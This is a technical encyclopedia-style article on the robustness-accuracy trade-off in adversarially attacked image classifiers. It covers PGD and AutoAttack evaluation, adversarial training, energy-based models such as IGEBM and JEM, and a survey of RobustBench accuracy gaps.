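# The trade-off between robustness and accuracy in image classifiers

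## How accuracy and robustness are measured

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns each image one label from a fixed list. In 2013 researchers reported that a change too slight for a person to notice can switch that label. In the best-known example, reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after someone adds a faint pattern of noise. Such a pattern is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is an adversarial example. Engineers can train classifiers to withstand these perturbations, but the resulting models usually label ordinary images less accurately than models trained without any defence. Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable, partly because they compare different numbers.

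Most of the evidence comes from three collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but in 100 classes, which makes it much harder. The version of ImageNet that robustness researchers use has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### What the attacker may change

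A CIFAR image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Each is an integer from 0 to 255, which software usually divides by 255 to give a value from 0 to 1. With a perturbation budget of ε = 8/255, an attacker can raise or lower every number by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, while a value of 3 can only become 0 to 11 because the result must still be a valid image.

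This rule limits the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation, which is its largest single entry. The main alternative is the ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of all 3,072 squared changes. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR is 0.5. An attacker could use all of it to move one colour value by half its range, or spread it evenly and move every value by a little over 2 levels. Moving every value by the full 8 levels, which the ℓ∞ rule permits, gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Robust accuracies under different budgets are therefore not comparable. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, set the budgets that most later work uses: 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2) for the two CIFAR sets, and 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet.

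The budget has to be small enough that the right label stays the same. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who can move every value by more than half its range can turn any image into a uniform grey square. Norm budgets are also a crude description of real attackers, who have no reason to respect them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) concedes this but defends the budgets as a minimum test, because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly also fail against an attacker with fewer limits. The paper also recommends assuming a "white-box" attack, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, since a defence that depends on secrecy rarely stays secret.

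### Robust accuracy and the PGD attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Those perturbations include leaving the image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Nobody can try every perturbation. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, evaluators run an attack and count the images that it fails to break. The resulting figure is an upper bound, and a better attack can only bring it down. (Certification methods work from the other side and prove lower bounds, but these often fall far below the true value.)

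The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses a loss, a number that rises as the model's probability for the correct label falls. PGD attacks a single image under an ℓ∞ budget as follows.

1. The attacker shifts each colour value by a random amount within the budget.
2. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each of the 3,072 values, this says whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
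3. Each value moves by a fixed step α, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. The size of the gradient doesn't matter here, because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately and moving one value costs nothing elsewhere.
4. Any value that has left the permitted range returns to the nearest edge of it. This is the "projection".
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4.

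In symbols, with θ for the model's weights, y for the correct label and Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

PGD-20 takes 20 such steps. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε from the original image. Mądry and colleagues tested both attacks on a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under PGD-20. The model and the budget of 8/255 were the same throughout, so the ten-point difference between FGSM and PGD-20 comes from the attack.

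Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find perturbations with a much higher loss. The conjecture has held up rather well for their own models, but it turned out to be badly wrong for many other defences.

### Weak attacks and misleading gradients

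Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size, which suits some models but not others, and its usual loss, cross-entropy. Multiplying all of a network's raw output scores by 1,000 doesn't change which label scores highest, so the classifier's predictions stay the same. But it pushes the probability of the correct label so close to 1 that the gradient of the loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. This can happen unintentionally. One CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy still scored 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack, but other attacks reduced its accuracy to about 40%.

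AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that automatically shorten their steps when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss built from a ratio of score differences, so multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change it. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

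Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model, and in 13 cases the drop was more than ten points. In the most extreme case, robust accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the AutoAttack ensemble. AutoAttack also changed the ranking of the models, which matters more for the trade-off. A 2019 model by Wang and Zhang had a clean accuracy of 92.82% and a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, compared with 87.14% and 47.04% for the older model by Mądry's group. The newer model therefore seemed to be much better on both measures, with no trade-off between them. Under AutoAttack, however, its robust accuracy was 26.93% and the older model's was 44.04%, which shows that a weak attack can hide a trade-off.

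Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients fail to point towards its adversarial examples, so an attack that relies on those gradients misses them even though they exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences that produce this effect by design and found three causes: operations that have no useful gradient, randomness inside the model, and very long chains of computation in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. Of nine defences from a single 2018 conference, seven depended on one of these. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training, the method of Mądry's group, was one of the two defences that did not depend on masking.

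Signs of gradient masking include a gradient-free attack outperforming a gradient-based one and a single-step attack outperforming an iterative one. An attack with an unlimited budget should succeed on every image, so if it doesn't, the attack is at fault. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes such a case in ballot-reading networks, where an iterative attack that could change every pixel completely still left 16% accuracy. RobustBench automatically issues a warning when a gradient-free attack does better than gradient-based ones. A model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% prompted this warning. AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 18.50%, with most of the later reduction due to the gradient-free Square Attack, and 30 restarts of Square Attack then reduced it to 7.40%.

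AutoAttack can overstate robustness, particularly for randomised models, which RobustBench excludes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) examined a CIFAR-10 defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network and from noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Its accuracy was 88.9% on clean images and 61.8% under AutoAttack. They then adapted the attack by replacing the step that combined the predictions with a plain average, finding perturbations for that easier model, averaging the gradients over many random runs, and applying the results to the real defence. Robust accuracy fell to about 11%. The test used only 100 images, but a gap of 50 points is far larger than sampling error. Attacks need checking as well, because a bug in their first version allowed perturbations ten times too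 large.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as still the standard tool for measuring robustness. Robust accuracy measured with PGD-20 alone is less reliable, and how much less depends on the kind of model.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

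min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximization, the weights stay fixed while the attacker looks for the perturbation δ of image x that raises the loss most. PGD finds an approximate solution. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. In practice, the two steps alternate. For each batch of images, the program runs a few steps of PGD against the current network, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their original labels. Each update changes the network slightly, so the program has to compute new perturbations for every batch. With seven PGD steps per update, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, training takes several times as much computation as usual.

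The results of adversarial training depend heavily on the attack used to generate the training examples. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with single-step FGSM at a large perturbation budget instead of PGD, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations FGSM produces, but they had no resistance to PGD and also did poorly on clean images.

Adversarial training with examples generated by projected gradient descent (PGD) makes a network more robust but lowers its accuracy on clean images. One wide network reached 87.3% clean accuracy after adversarial training, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. The adversarially trained version had 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack (PGD-20), while an undefended network's accuracy is close to zero. Because only the training differs, this comparison is about the cleanest way to observe the trade-off.

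### Two ways to fail

An image can fail the robust-accuracy test in two ways. The model may label it wrongly before anyone touches it. Or the model may label it correctly, but with the decision boundary (the surface in the space of images where the model's label changes) so close that a perturbation within the budget can cross it. No image does both, so the shares add up:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

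*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) states the identity in this form and uses it as the basis for TRADES, a training method that penalizes the second term separately. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model above has a clean error of 12.7% and a robust error of 54.2% under PGD-20, which leaves a boundary error of 41.5%. Most of the images it misclassifies under attack are therefore ones it classifies correctly without the attack. The true boundary error may be higher, since PGD-20 can miss perturbations that would fool the model.

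In these terms, the trade-off is the claim that reducing boundary error tends to increase clean error. The identity does not imply this, because it would also hold for a model with both errors at zero.

### Two meanings of "most robust"

The "most robust" model in a comparison can mean the one with the highest robust accuracy or the one that keeps the largest share of its clean accuracy. This retained share is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. Both measures are in use. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026), for instance, gives its main results only for images that the model initially labelled correctly, and multiplies by clean accuracy in an appendix to recover robust accuracy.

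Robust accuracy and the share of correct answers a model retains under attack can rank models differently. In Croce and Hein's AutoAttack results, a model by Pang and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 80.89% and a robust accuracy of 43.48%, so it retains 54% of its correct answers. The model by Mądry's group has a higher robust accuracy, 44.04%, but retains a smaller share, 51%, because its clean accuracy is 87.14%.

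Retained share alone can be badly misleading. Suppose a classifier outputs "cat" for every image and is tested on ten classes, including cats, with equally many images in each. Its clean accuracy is 10%, and because no perturbation can change its output, its robust accuracy is also 10%. Its retained share is therefore 100%, and its boundary error is zero because it has no decision boundary. This classifier is useless, yet it has a higher retained share than the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), which retains about 80%, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) notes in a footnote that a constant classifier is robust without being accurate. Constant classifiers also arise in practice. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting one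 fixed class, although ordinary training had given the same networks good accuracy.

Robust accuracy is harder to inflate in this way, because a model has to label an image correctly before it can keep that label under attack. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy, which also constrains what a ranking can mean. For given clean accuracies among the other models, the lower the top-ranked model's clean accuracy, the more accuracy the others must have lost under attack. For example, if a model with 45% clean accuracy has the highest robust accuracy in a group whose other members all reach 90% or more on clean images, each of the others must have robust accuracy below 45%, and so must have lost more than half of its correct answers under attack.

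Undefended networks lose accuracy very easily under attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ordinarily trained network from Mądry and colleagues fell from 99.2% to 6.4% accuracy under single-step FGSM, though the perturbation budget was large. Compared with such networks, a mediocre classifier with some resistance to attack can rank first on robust accuracy and last on clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy may be low because it is a weak classifier, not because it is robust.

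## A hybrid energy-based model with the highest robustness and the lowest accuracy

*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) compared several hybrid models, which can both classify images and generate new ones, on CIFAR-10. Of these, IGEBM, the model from *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models* (Du and Mordatch, 2019), had the highest accuracy under attack (32.19%) and the lowest accuracy on clean images (45.06%). IGEBM works quite differently from an ordinary classifier, and this accounts for at least some of its low accuracy.

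### Energy and probability

An energy-based model gives each image x a single number, its energy E(x). Low energy means that the image is probable. The Boltzmann distribution, which comes from physics, turns energies into probabilities:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

The normalising constant Z is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over all possible images, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Comparing two images doesn't require Z. An image with energy 2 is e³ (about 20) times as probable as one with energy 5, whatever Z is.

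The probability of a single image depends on Z, which nobody can compute exactly for photographs. Even at CIFAR's small image size, the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. Du and Mordatch tried to estimate Z for CIFAR-10 with over 300,000 sampling runs, which took more than two days, but their upper and lower bounds were still far apart.

### How IGEBM learns its energies

Training should make the real images probable. This means minimising the average of −log p(x) over the training set, and the gradient of that quantity with respect to the network's weights θ has a convenient form:

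E over real images x⁺ of [∇θ E(x⁺)] − E over model samples x⁻ of [∇θ E(x⁻)]

The E before each bracket is an average, and the E inside is the energy. The samples x⁻ are images drawn from the model's distribution. A training step moves against this gradient, so it lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of the samples. Raising the energy of the samples is necessary because of Z. If the network lowered the energy of every image by the same amount, Z would grow to match and no probability would change.

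The hard part is drawing the samples. Du and Mordatch used Langevin sampling, which starts from some image and repeatedly moves it towards lower energy while adding a little random noise ω:

xₖ = xₖ₋₁ − (λ/2) ∇ₓE(xₖ₋₁) + ω, with ω drawn from N(0, λ)

This procedure closely resembles PGD, except that it lowers an energy instead of raising a loss, and no budget keeps it near a real image. With infinitely many, infinitely small steps, its results would follow the Boltzmann distribution exactly. The real procedure is much rougher, using 60 steps with a step size of 10 for CIFAR-10. By the formula, the noise should then have a standard deviation of about 3, which would overwhelm colour values that run from 0 to 1. Du and Mordatch set it to 0.005 instead.

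One round of training goes as follows.

1. The program takes a batch of 128 real images.
2. It picks starting points for an equal number of samples. With 95% probability a starting point comes from the replay buffer, a store of 10,000 samples from earlier rounds, and otherwise it is pure random noise.
3. It runs 60 Langevin steps from each starting point.
4. It updates the weights to lower the energy of the real images and raise the energy of the samples.
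5. It puts the new samples into the buffer.

The buffer lets a sample go through many rounds of 60 steps, so it can move much further from random noise than it could in one round.

Du and Mordatch also added two forms of regularisation. One was spectral normalisation, which rescales the weights of every layer so that the layer cannot enlarge the difference between two inputs. This limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. The other was a mild penalty on the square of the energies, which stops them from becoming very large. Both were meant to keep the sampling and the arithmetic stable, although spectral normalisation may also have affected robustness.

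### Choosing the label with the lowest energy

IGEBM classifies an image by computing an energy for each label and choosing the label with the lowest energy. The network has a separate set of gains and biases for each of the ten classes, and runs the same image through once with each set. The gains multiply the network's internal features, and the biases shift them. Du and Mordatch reported a clean accuracy of 49.6% for this method on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%.

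The rule leaves something out. Each class has its own distribution, p(x|y) = exp(−E_y(x)) / Z_y, with its own normalising constant. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule says that the most probable label is the one with the lowest value of

E_y(x) + log Z_y

IGEBM compares only the energies, because the constants are unknown. Suppose an image has energy 3 as a cat and 4 as a dog, and log Z is 2 for cats and 0 for dogs. The sums are 5 for cat and 4 for dog, so "dog" is the better answer because its sum is lower. But the model predicts "cat", which has the lower energy. The same bias towards cats would affect every other image.

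Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, attributed IGEBM's poor accuracy to these unknown constants. They tested this on their own hybrid model, JEM, which normally reaches 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they trained it with separate class distributions, as in IGEBM, its accuracy fell to 30.1%.

That is strong evidence that the training objective causes the low accuracy, but weaker evidence about the constants. The IGEBM objective also has another weakness: it never directly compares labels. Training on a photograph of a cat lowers its "cat" energy, but nothing in the loss directly raises its "dog" energy. An ordinary classification loss makes this comparison for every training image, and the experiment removed that loss too. A narrower test would keep a trained IGEBM unchanged and fit one offset per class to stand in for log Z_y.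 If accuracy stayed near 50%, the constants could not be the main problem. Neither team reports such a test.

### JEM, which starts from a classifier

JEM, short for joint energy-based model, avoids the problem by starting from an ordinary classifier. Such a network produces one raw score per label, called a logit, which we can write as f(x)[y]. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

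p(y|x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ exp(f(x)[y′]), with the sum over all labels y′

Adding the same number to every logit changes none of these probabilities, so ordinary training leaves the overall level of the logits free. Grathwohl and colleagues noticed that this level could carry information about the image itself. They defined two energies, one for an image together with a label and one for the image alone:

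E(x, y) = −f(x)[y]

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f(x)[y]), with the sum over all labels y

All labels now share one normalising constant. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels it and leaves the usual softmax, so JEM can classify images without knowing the constant's value.

Its training objective has two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

The first part is the ordinary classification objective, which the program can compute exactly. The second is energy training like IGEBM's, with 20 Langevin steps per update and a replay buffer. Grathwohl and colleagues also tried other ways to split log p(x, y), including the one that gave 30.1%, and found them considerably worse.

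JEM reached 92.9% accuracy, 2.9 points below an ordinary classifier with a similar network. Most of this loss came from removing batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales a network's features using the other images in the batch. Removing it reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 95.8% to 93.6%. The energy term seems to have lowered accuracy by only about 0.7 points, but it made training runs diverge regularly. The researchers had to restart them, often with a lower learning rate or more sampling steps.

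### The 2021 comparison

Zhu and colleagues compared the two models with JEAT, a version of JEM that they trained on adversarial images (*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) later combined JEM with adversarial training too). They attacked the models using PGD-20 with a budget of 8/255. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Retained share | Boundary error |
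| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IGEBM | 45.06% | 32.19% | 71% | 12.87% |
| JEAT | 85.16% | 30.55% | 36% | 54.61% |
| JEM | 92.90% | 6.11% | 7% | 86.79% |

A fourth hybrid, Glow, has a clean accuracy of 67.6% but no robustness figure, so the robustness ranking covers only three models. Their order on robust accuracy is the reverse of their order on clean accuracy.

The gaps are very uneven, though. JEAT's robust accuracy is 24.4 points higher than JEM's, and its clean accuracy is 7.7 points lower. That could well be a trade-off, particularly as JEAT is a modified JEM. IGEBM's robust accuracy is only 1.6 points higher than JEAT's, while its clean accuracy is 40 points lower. IGEBM's robustness probably doesn't explain that 40-point gap, since JEAT is almost as robust.

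IGEBM's small lead is also less certain than the two decimal places suggest. Its clean accuracy is 49.6% according to Du and Mordatch, 49.1% according to Grathwohl and colleagues, and 47.14% according to *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020). The highest of these figures is 4.5 points above the 45.06% in the table, a gap almost three times IGEBM's lead over JEAT.

Hill and colleagues also report a robust accuracy of 32.19%. Two independent evaluations would be unlikely to match to the second decimal on robust accuracy while differing by two points on clean accuracy. One group may have taken the number from another's paper, in which case the two IGEBM figures in the 2021 table might come from different tests. Zhu and colleagues do not explain how they obtained either figure. The retained share would change little, since 32.19% is still 65% of the highest clean figure.

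### Early claims and stronger attacks

PGD-20 is a modest attack, and both energy-based models looked more robust in their first evaluations than in later ones.

Du and Mordatch attacked IGEBM's ten energies with PGD-20. Before classifying the attacked image, they ran ten Langevin steps on it, which might undo some of the perturbation. The attack did not account for these steps. They also tried an attack that did, and found it less successful. They concluded that IGEBM was more robust than the adversarially trained network from Mądry's group at ℓ∞ budgets above 13/255. At the usual budget of 8/255, that network was still more robust.

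Grathwohl and colleagues then ran a stronger attack on IGEBM. It followed the gradient through the sampling steps, took 40 PGD steps and started from 20 random points. They used only 300 test images because each attack took so much computation. Under this attack, IGEBM overtook the adversarially trained network at a budget of 18/255, up from 13/255.

JEM's own results changed more in later tests. Grathwohl and colleagues wrote that JEM "achieves considerable robustness without sacrificing discriminative performance", and that with more sampling steps before classification its robustness approached that of specialised methods. They acknowledged that it was less robust than adversarial training at many perturbation budgets. Hill and colleagues later measured JEM's robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 as 9.29% without sampling and 12.55% with ten sampling steps. Zhu and colleagues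 tested the published model with a standard evaluation and got 6.11%.

An undefended classifier scored 0% in the tests by Hill and colleagues, so energy training had made JEM somewhat more robust. But JEM still classified at most about one image in eleven correctly under attack, far fewer than an adversarially trained model.

IGEBM's 32.19% could fall in the same way. The 2021 comparison has no AutoAttack results, so the figure is an upper bound from a single kind of attack. Grathwohl and colleagues tried two gradient-free attacks on JEM, and PGD did more damage than either, which is some evidence against gradient masking in that model. They tested IGEBM only with gradient-based attacks. AutoAttack would probably lower JEAT's score too, and because IGEBM and JEAT are only 1.6 points apart, it could easily change which of them comes first.

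### Robust only for a hybrid

IGEBM's first place for robustness also depends on which models are compared. The adversarially trained network from Mądry's group scored 87.30% on clean images and 47.04% under PGD-20 when Zhang and colleagues tested it at almost the same budget. That is 42 points better than IGEBM on clean images and 15 points better under attack, so a model of the period could be more robust than IGEBM without its low clean accuracy.

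IGEBM retains 71% of its correct answers under attack, compared with 54% for the other model. A 2018 network by Wong and colleagues in the same set of results retains 87%, with a clean accuracy of 27.07% and a robust accuracy of 23.54%, but it classifies fewer images correctly than either of the other two, with or without an attack.

The comparison can't isolate the cause of IGEBM's robustness either, because the models differ in too many ways. IGEBM is a fairly small network of about 5 million parameters, with spectral normalisation in every layer, and is trained without an ordinary classification loss. JEM and JEAT use a much wider network and include that loss. IGEBM trains with 60 Langevin steps per update and JEM with 20. Any of these differences could affect either kind of accuracy.

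### Possible sources of IGEBM's robustness

Zhu and colleagues proposed that energy training makes the energy function smooth around real images. The samples start far from those images and move towards low energy. Training then raises the energy of the samples and lowers the energy of the real images, which should leave a broad region of low energy around the real images. A small perturbation within that region changes the energy very little.

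Adversarial training would reach a similar result in the opposite way, by finding high-energy images right next to a real one and lowering their energy. Zhu and colleagues tracked energies during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and found that the attack raised the energy of an image under its correct label and the weight update lowered it again. They also plotted energies around individual photographs and found that the surface was flatter for an adversarially trained network than for an ordinary one. These measurements support their account of adversarial training but did not include IGEBM.

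The two kinds of training also look alike mathematically. Yang and Ji (2021), in *JEM++*, ignored the noise in Langevin sampling and assumed that each run reaches the lowest energy it can. Energy training then becomes, approximately,

max over θ of [ min over x of E(x) − E(x_real) ]

Like adversarial training, this method has an inner search over images and an outer search over weights. Yang and Ji inferred that energy-based models should be more robust than ordinary classifiers. Under PGD attacks, JEM++, their faster and more stable version of JEM, was more robust than an ordinary classifier and about as robust as JEM. An adversarially trained network was more robust than both JEM and JEM++.

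JEM is trained in much the same way as IGEBM but keeps only 7% of its correct answers. Something other than energy training must therefore account for most of the difference between the two models, unless IGEBM's figure is badly inflated.

Spectral normalisation is one possible explanation for the model's robustness. It limits how quickly the energies can change as the image changes, so an attacker who can make only small changes to the image may be unable to reverse the order of the energies. But the constraint can also shrink the gaps between the energies of different classes, which would make their order easier to reverse. Du and Mordatch tested how the energy penalty and the step size affected the model's likelihood on handwritten digits, but they did not report its robustness without spectral normalisation.

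The missing classification loss could also matter. That loss rewards a network for using any pattern that separates the labels, including faint ones that an attacker can easily alter. IGEBM is trained to model whole images, so it may rely less on such patterns. If this conjecture is right, it would explain both the model's low accuracy and its robustness, and the trade-off between them would be real. The JEM variant with 30.1% accuracy also lacks the classification loss, so attacking it would help test the conjecture, but Grathwohl and colleagues did not report doing so.

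A less interesting possibility is that IGEBM gets only the easy images right. A clear photograph of a ship on open water may be far from the decision boundary in any model. A classifier that succeeds only on images like this would have a high retained share without being especially robust. One could check this by attacking JEAT on the images that IGEBM labels correctly and counting how many JEAT still gets right.

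### Changing only the number of sampling steps

A better way to look for a trade-off is to change one setting of the same model. In *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, Yang, Su and Ji (2022) did this by training SADA-JEM, an improved JEM, with different numbers of Langevin steps per update (K). SADA-JEM adds an optimiser that looks for weights whose neighbours also give a low loss, and it leaves cropped and shifted copies of the training images out of the energy term.

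| K | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 95.5% | 75.0% |
| 10 | 96.0% | 76.4% |
| 20 | 96.1% | 77.3% |

More steps gave higher clean accuracy and lower robustness. Yang and colleagues describe the loss of robustness as significant, but they show it only as curves under PGD, without exact figures. The gain in accuracy on CIFAR-10 is small, and the difference between 10 and 20 steps is ten test images out of 10,000, which could be chance. The gain of 2.3 points on CIFAR-100 is more convincing. These models share a design, so comparing them gives much better evidence of a trade-off than comparing IGEBM with JEM.

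Yang and colleagues attribute the result to where the samples end up. After a few steps, a sample still has fairly high energy and is some way from the real images, but more steps lower its energy and bring it closer to them. Training then raises the energy of points right beside the real images, so the energy climbs steeply around them and a small perturbation has a larger effect. The explanation fits the trend, but they did not measure the distances or the steepness separately in the robustness experiment.

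This also makes IGEBM's robustness harder to explain. IGEBM uses 60 steps per update, so it should be less robust than any of these models if the number of steps mattered most. Either its other features outweigh the effect of the extra steps, or that effect does not apply to its kind of training.

Sampling steps can also change the balance between robustness and accuracy after training. Hill and colleagues took an ordinary classifier with 95.3% clean accuracy and no robustness, and trained a separate energy-based model on the same images. Before classifying an image, their system runs Langevin steps on it to remove any perturbation, then averages the classifier's outputs over many runs. Up to 100 steps gave almost no protection, but robustness then grew gradually and levelled off at around 2,000 steps.

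They chose 1,500 steps as a compromise between robustness, clean accuracy and computing time. Clean accuracy was 84.12%. Robust accuracy was 78.91% under a plain PGD attack that targeted the classifier and ignored the sampling, but 54.90% under an attack designed for this defence. Given that 24-point difference, the lower figure may also be too high. The classifier itself never changed, so the 11-point loss on clean images comes from the processing that protects it.

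## The accuracy cost across 186 robust models

IGEBM came first on robustness and last on clean accuracy in a comparison of only three models. In July 2026 Bunzel compared 186 entries from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary models, meaning those without adversarial training. Papers on robustness report a robust model's clean accuracy, say 84%, but rarely the same network's accuracy after ordinary training, so a reader usually can't tell whether making the model robust lowered its accuracy by 2 points or 10.

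Bunzel subtracted the clean accuracy of an ordinary model, the reference, from the clean accuracy of each robust model. A gap of −5 means that the robust model correctly labels five fewer images in every hundred than the reference does. The leaderboard has four tracks, one for each combination of a dataset and one of the perturbation budgets given earlier.

### Choosing the ordinary model

The size of the gap depends heavily on the reference. The "best" reference is the highest clean accuracy on Papers with Code, a website that lists published results: 99.50% for CIFAR-10, 96.08% for CIFAR-100 and 91.00% for ImageNet. The "median" is the middle result on the same lists. The "same-year" reference is the best result published by the year of the robust model. The "same-architecture" reference is the published accuracy of an ordinary network with the same design.

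Someone choosing a model to deploy may want the first of these, because it shows how much accuracy they would give up by not using the best classifier available. But it can't isolate the accuracy lost to robustness, because CoCa, which holds the ImageNet record, is a very large model that learned from images and captions far beyond ImageNet. Bunzel also computed a "best" reference meant to exclude models that used extra data, but it is still 91.00%, so the filter evidently missed CoCa.

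The same-year reference makes little difference, because the CIFAR records date from 2019 and 2020 and the ImageNet record from 2022. The median is sensitive to which models are listed. Each CIFAR dataset has only 20 to 22 ordinary models. The 105 for ImageNet range in accuracy from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the lowest scores belong to models trained on only one or a few examples of each class.

The same-architecture reference is therefore the best remaining measure of the accuracy lost to robustness. Bunzel found references for 184 of the 186 models. Of these, 90 are direct matches and 94 are the accuracies of related networks. The table gives the mean gap in percentage points, with the number of direct matches in brackets.

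| Track | Models | Best | Median | Same year | Same architecture | Direct matches only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | 98 | −12.01 | −11.41 | −11.92 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | 20 | −7.71 | −7.11 | −7.70 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100 ℓ∞ | 38 | −29.47 | −24.34 | −29.40 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet ℓ∞ | 30 | −17.88 | −9.48 | −17.76 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30) |

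On CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, more than a third of the accuracy gap to the best model disappears when the models compared have the same architecture. The remaining gap is close to the 7.9 points that Mądry's group lost when they trained the same wide network adversarially instead of normally. The ℓ2 gap is smaller, as expected with a much tighter perturbation budget.

The CIFAR-100 figure of −17.47 is too large, apparently because Bunzel used a CIFAR-10 accuracy as a reference. The most robust model on the CIFAR-100 track is a WideResNet-70-16 (the numbers give its depth in layers and a multiplier for its width). Its clean accuracy is 75.13%, which Bunzel lists as 20.21 points below its reference. The reference must therefore be 95.34%, which is the accuracy of an ordinary WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75%.

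Nine of the 38 CIFAR-100 entries contain a WideResNet-70-16. If all nine have the wrong reference accuracy, replacing it with 80.75% changes the mean gap to about −14.0, almost the same as the gap for direct matches. CIFAR-100 would still have the largest accuracy loss of the four tracks.

### Robust models that seem to beat their reference

Bunzel reports two cases in which a robust model is more accurate than the reference model with the same architecture, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 ℓ2 and by 0.39 points on ImageNet. Neither is good evidence that a model can be made robust without losing accuracy.

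The ImageNet case doesn't seem to be a robust model. Croce and colleagues list 29 robust models on this track, plus an undefended ResNet-50 with 76.52% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The robust models' mean clean accuracy is 73.01%. Including the undefended network raises the mean to 73.12%, the figure Bunzel gives. The usual published weights for an ordinary ResNet-50 score 76.13%, exactly 0.39 points less than the undefended entry. The "robust" model and its reference are therefore probably two ordinary versions of the same network. Leaving this entry out would widen the mean ImageNet gap from −8.52 to about −8.8.

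The ℓ2 case is a WideResNet-70-16 with 95.74% clean accuracy. Bunzel had no published accuracy for an ordinary network of this design, so he used the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, at 95.34%, as a stand-in. Two other robust versions of WideResNet-70-16, at 95.54% and 95.51%, are also more accurate than the stand-in, so the count of two cases is wrong. All three are below 96.00%, the survey's figure for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which is also smaller than WideResNet-70-16. Among the nine direct matches on this track, the closest robust model is 0.84 points below its reference.

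Correcting the CIFAR-100 references would create two new exceptions, with clean accuracies of 85.21% and 83.08% (MixedNUTS) against a reference of 80.75%. Both systems combine a robust classifier with an ordinary one, so the fair comparison is with the ordinary classifier each one contains, not with a WideResNet.

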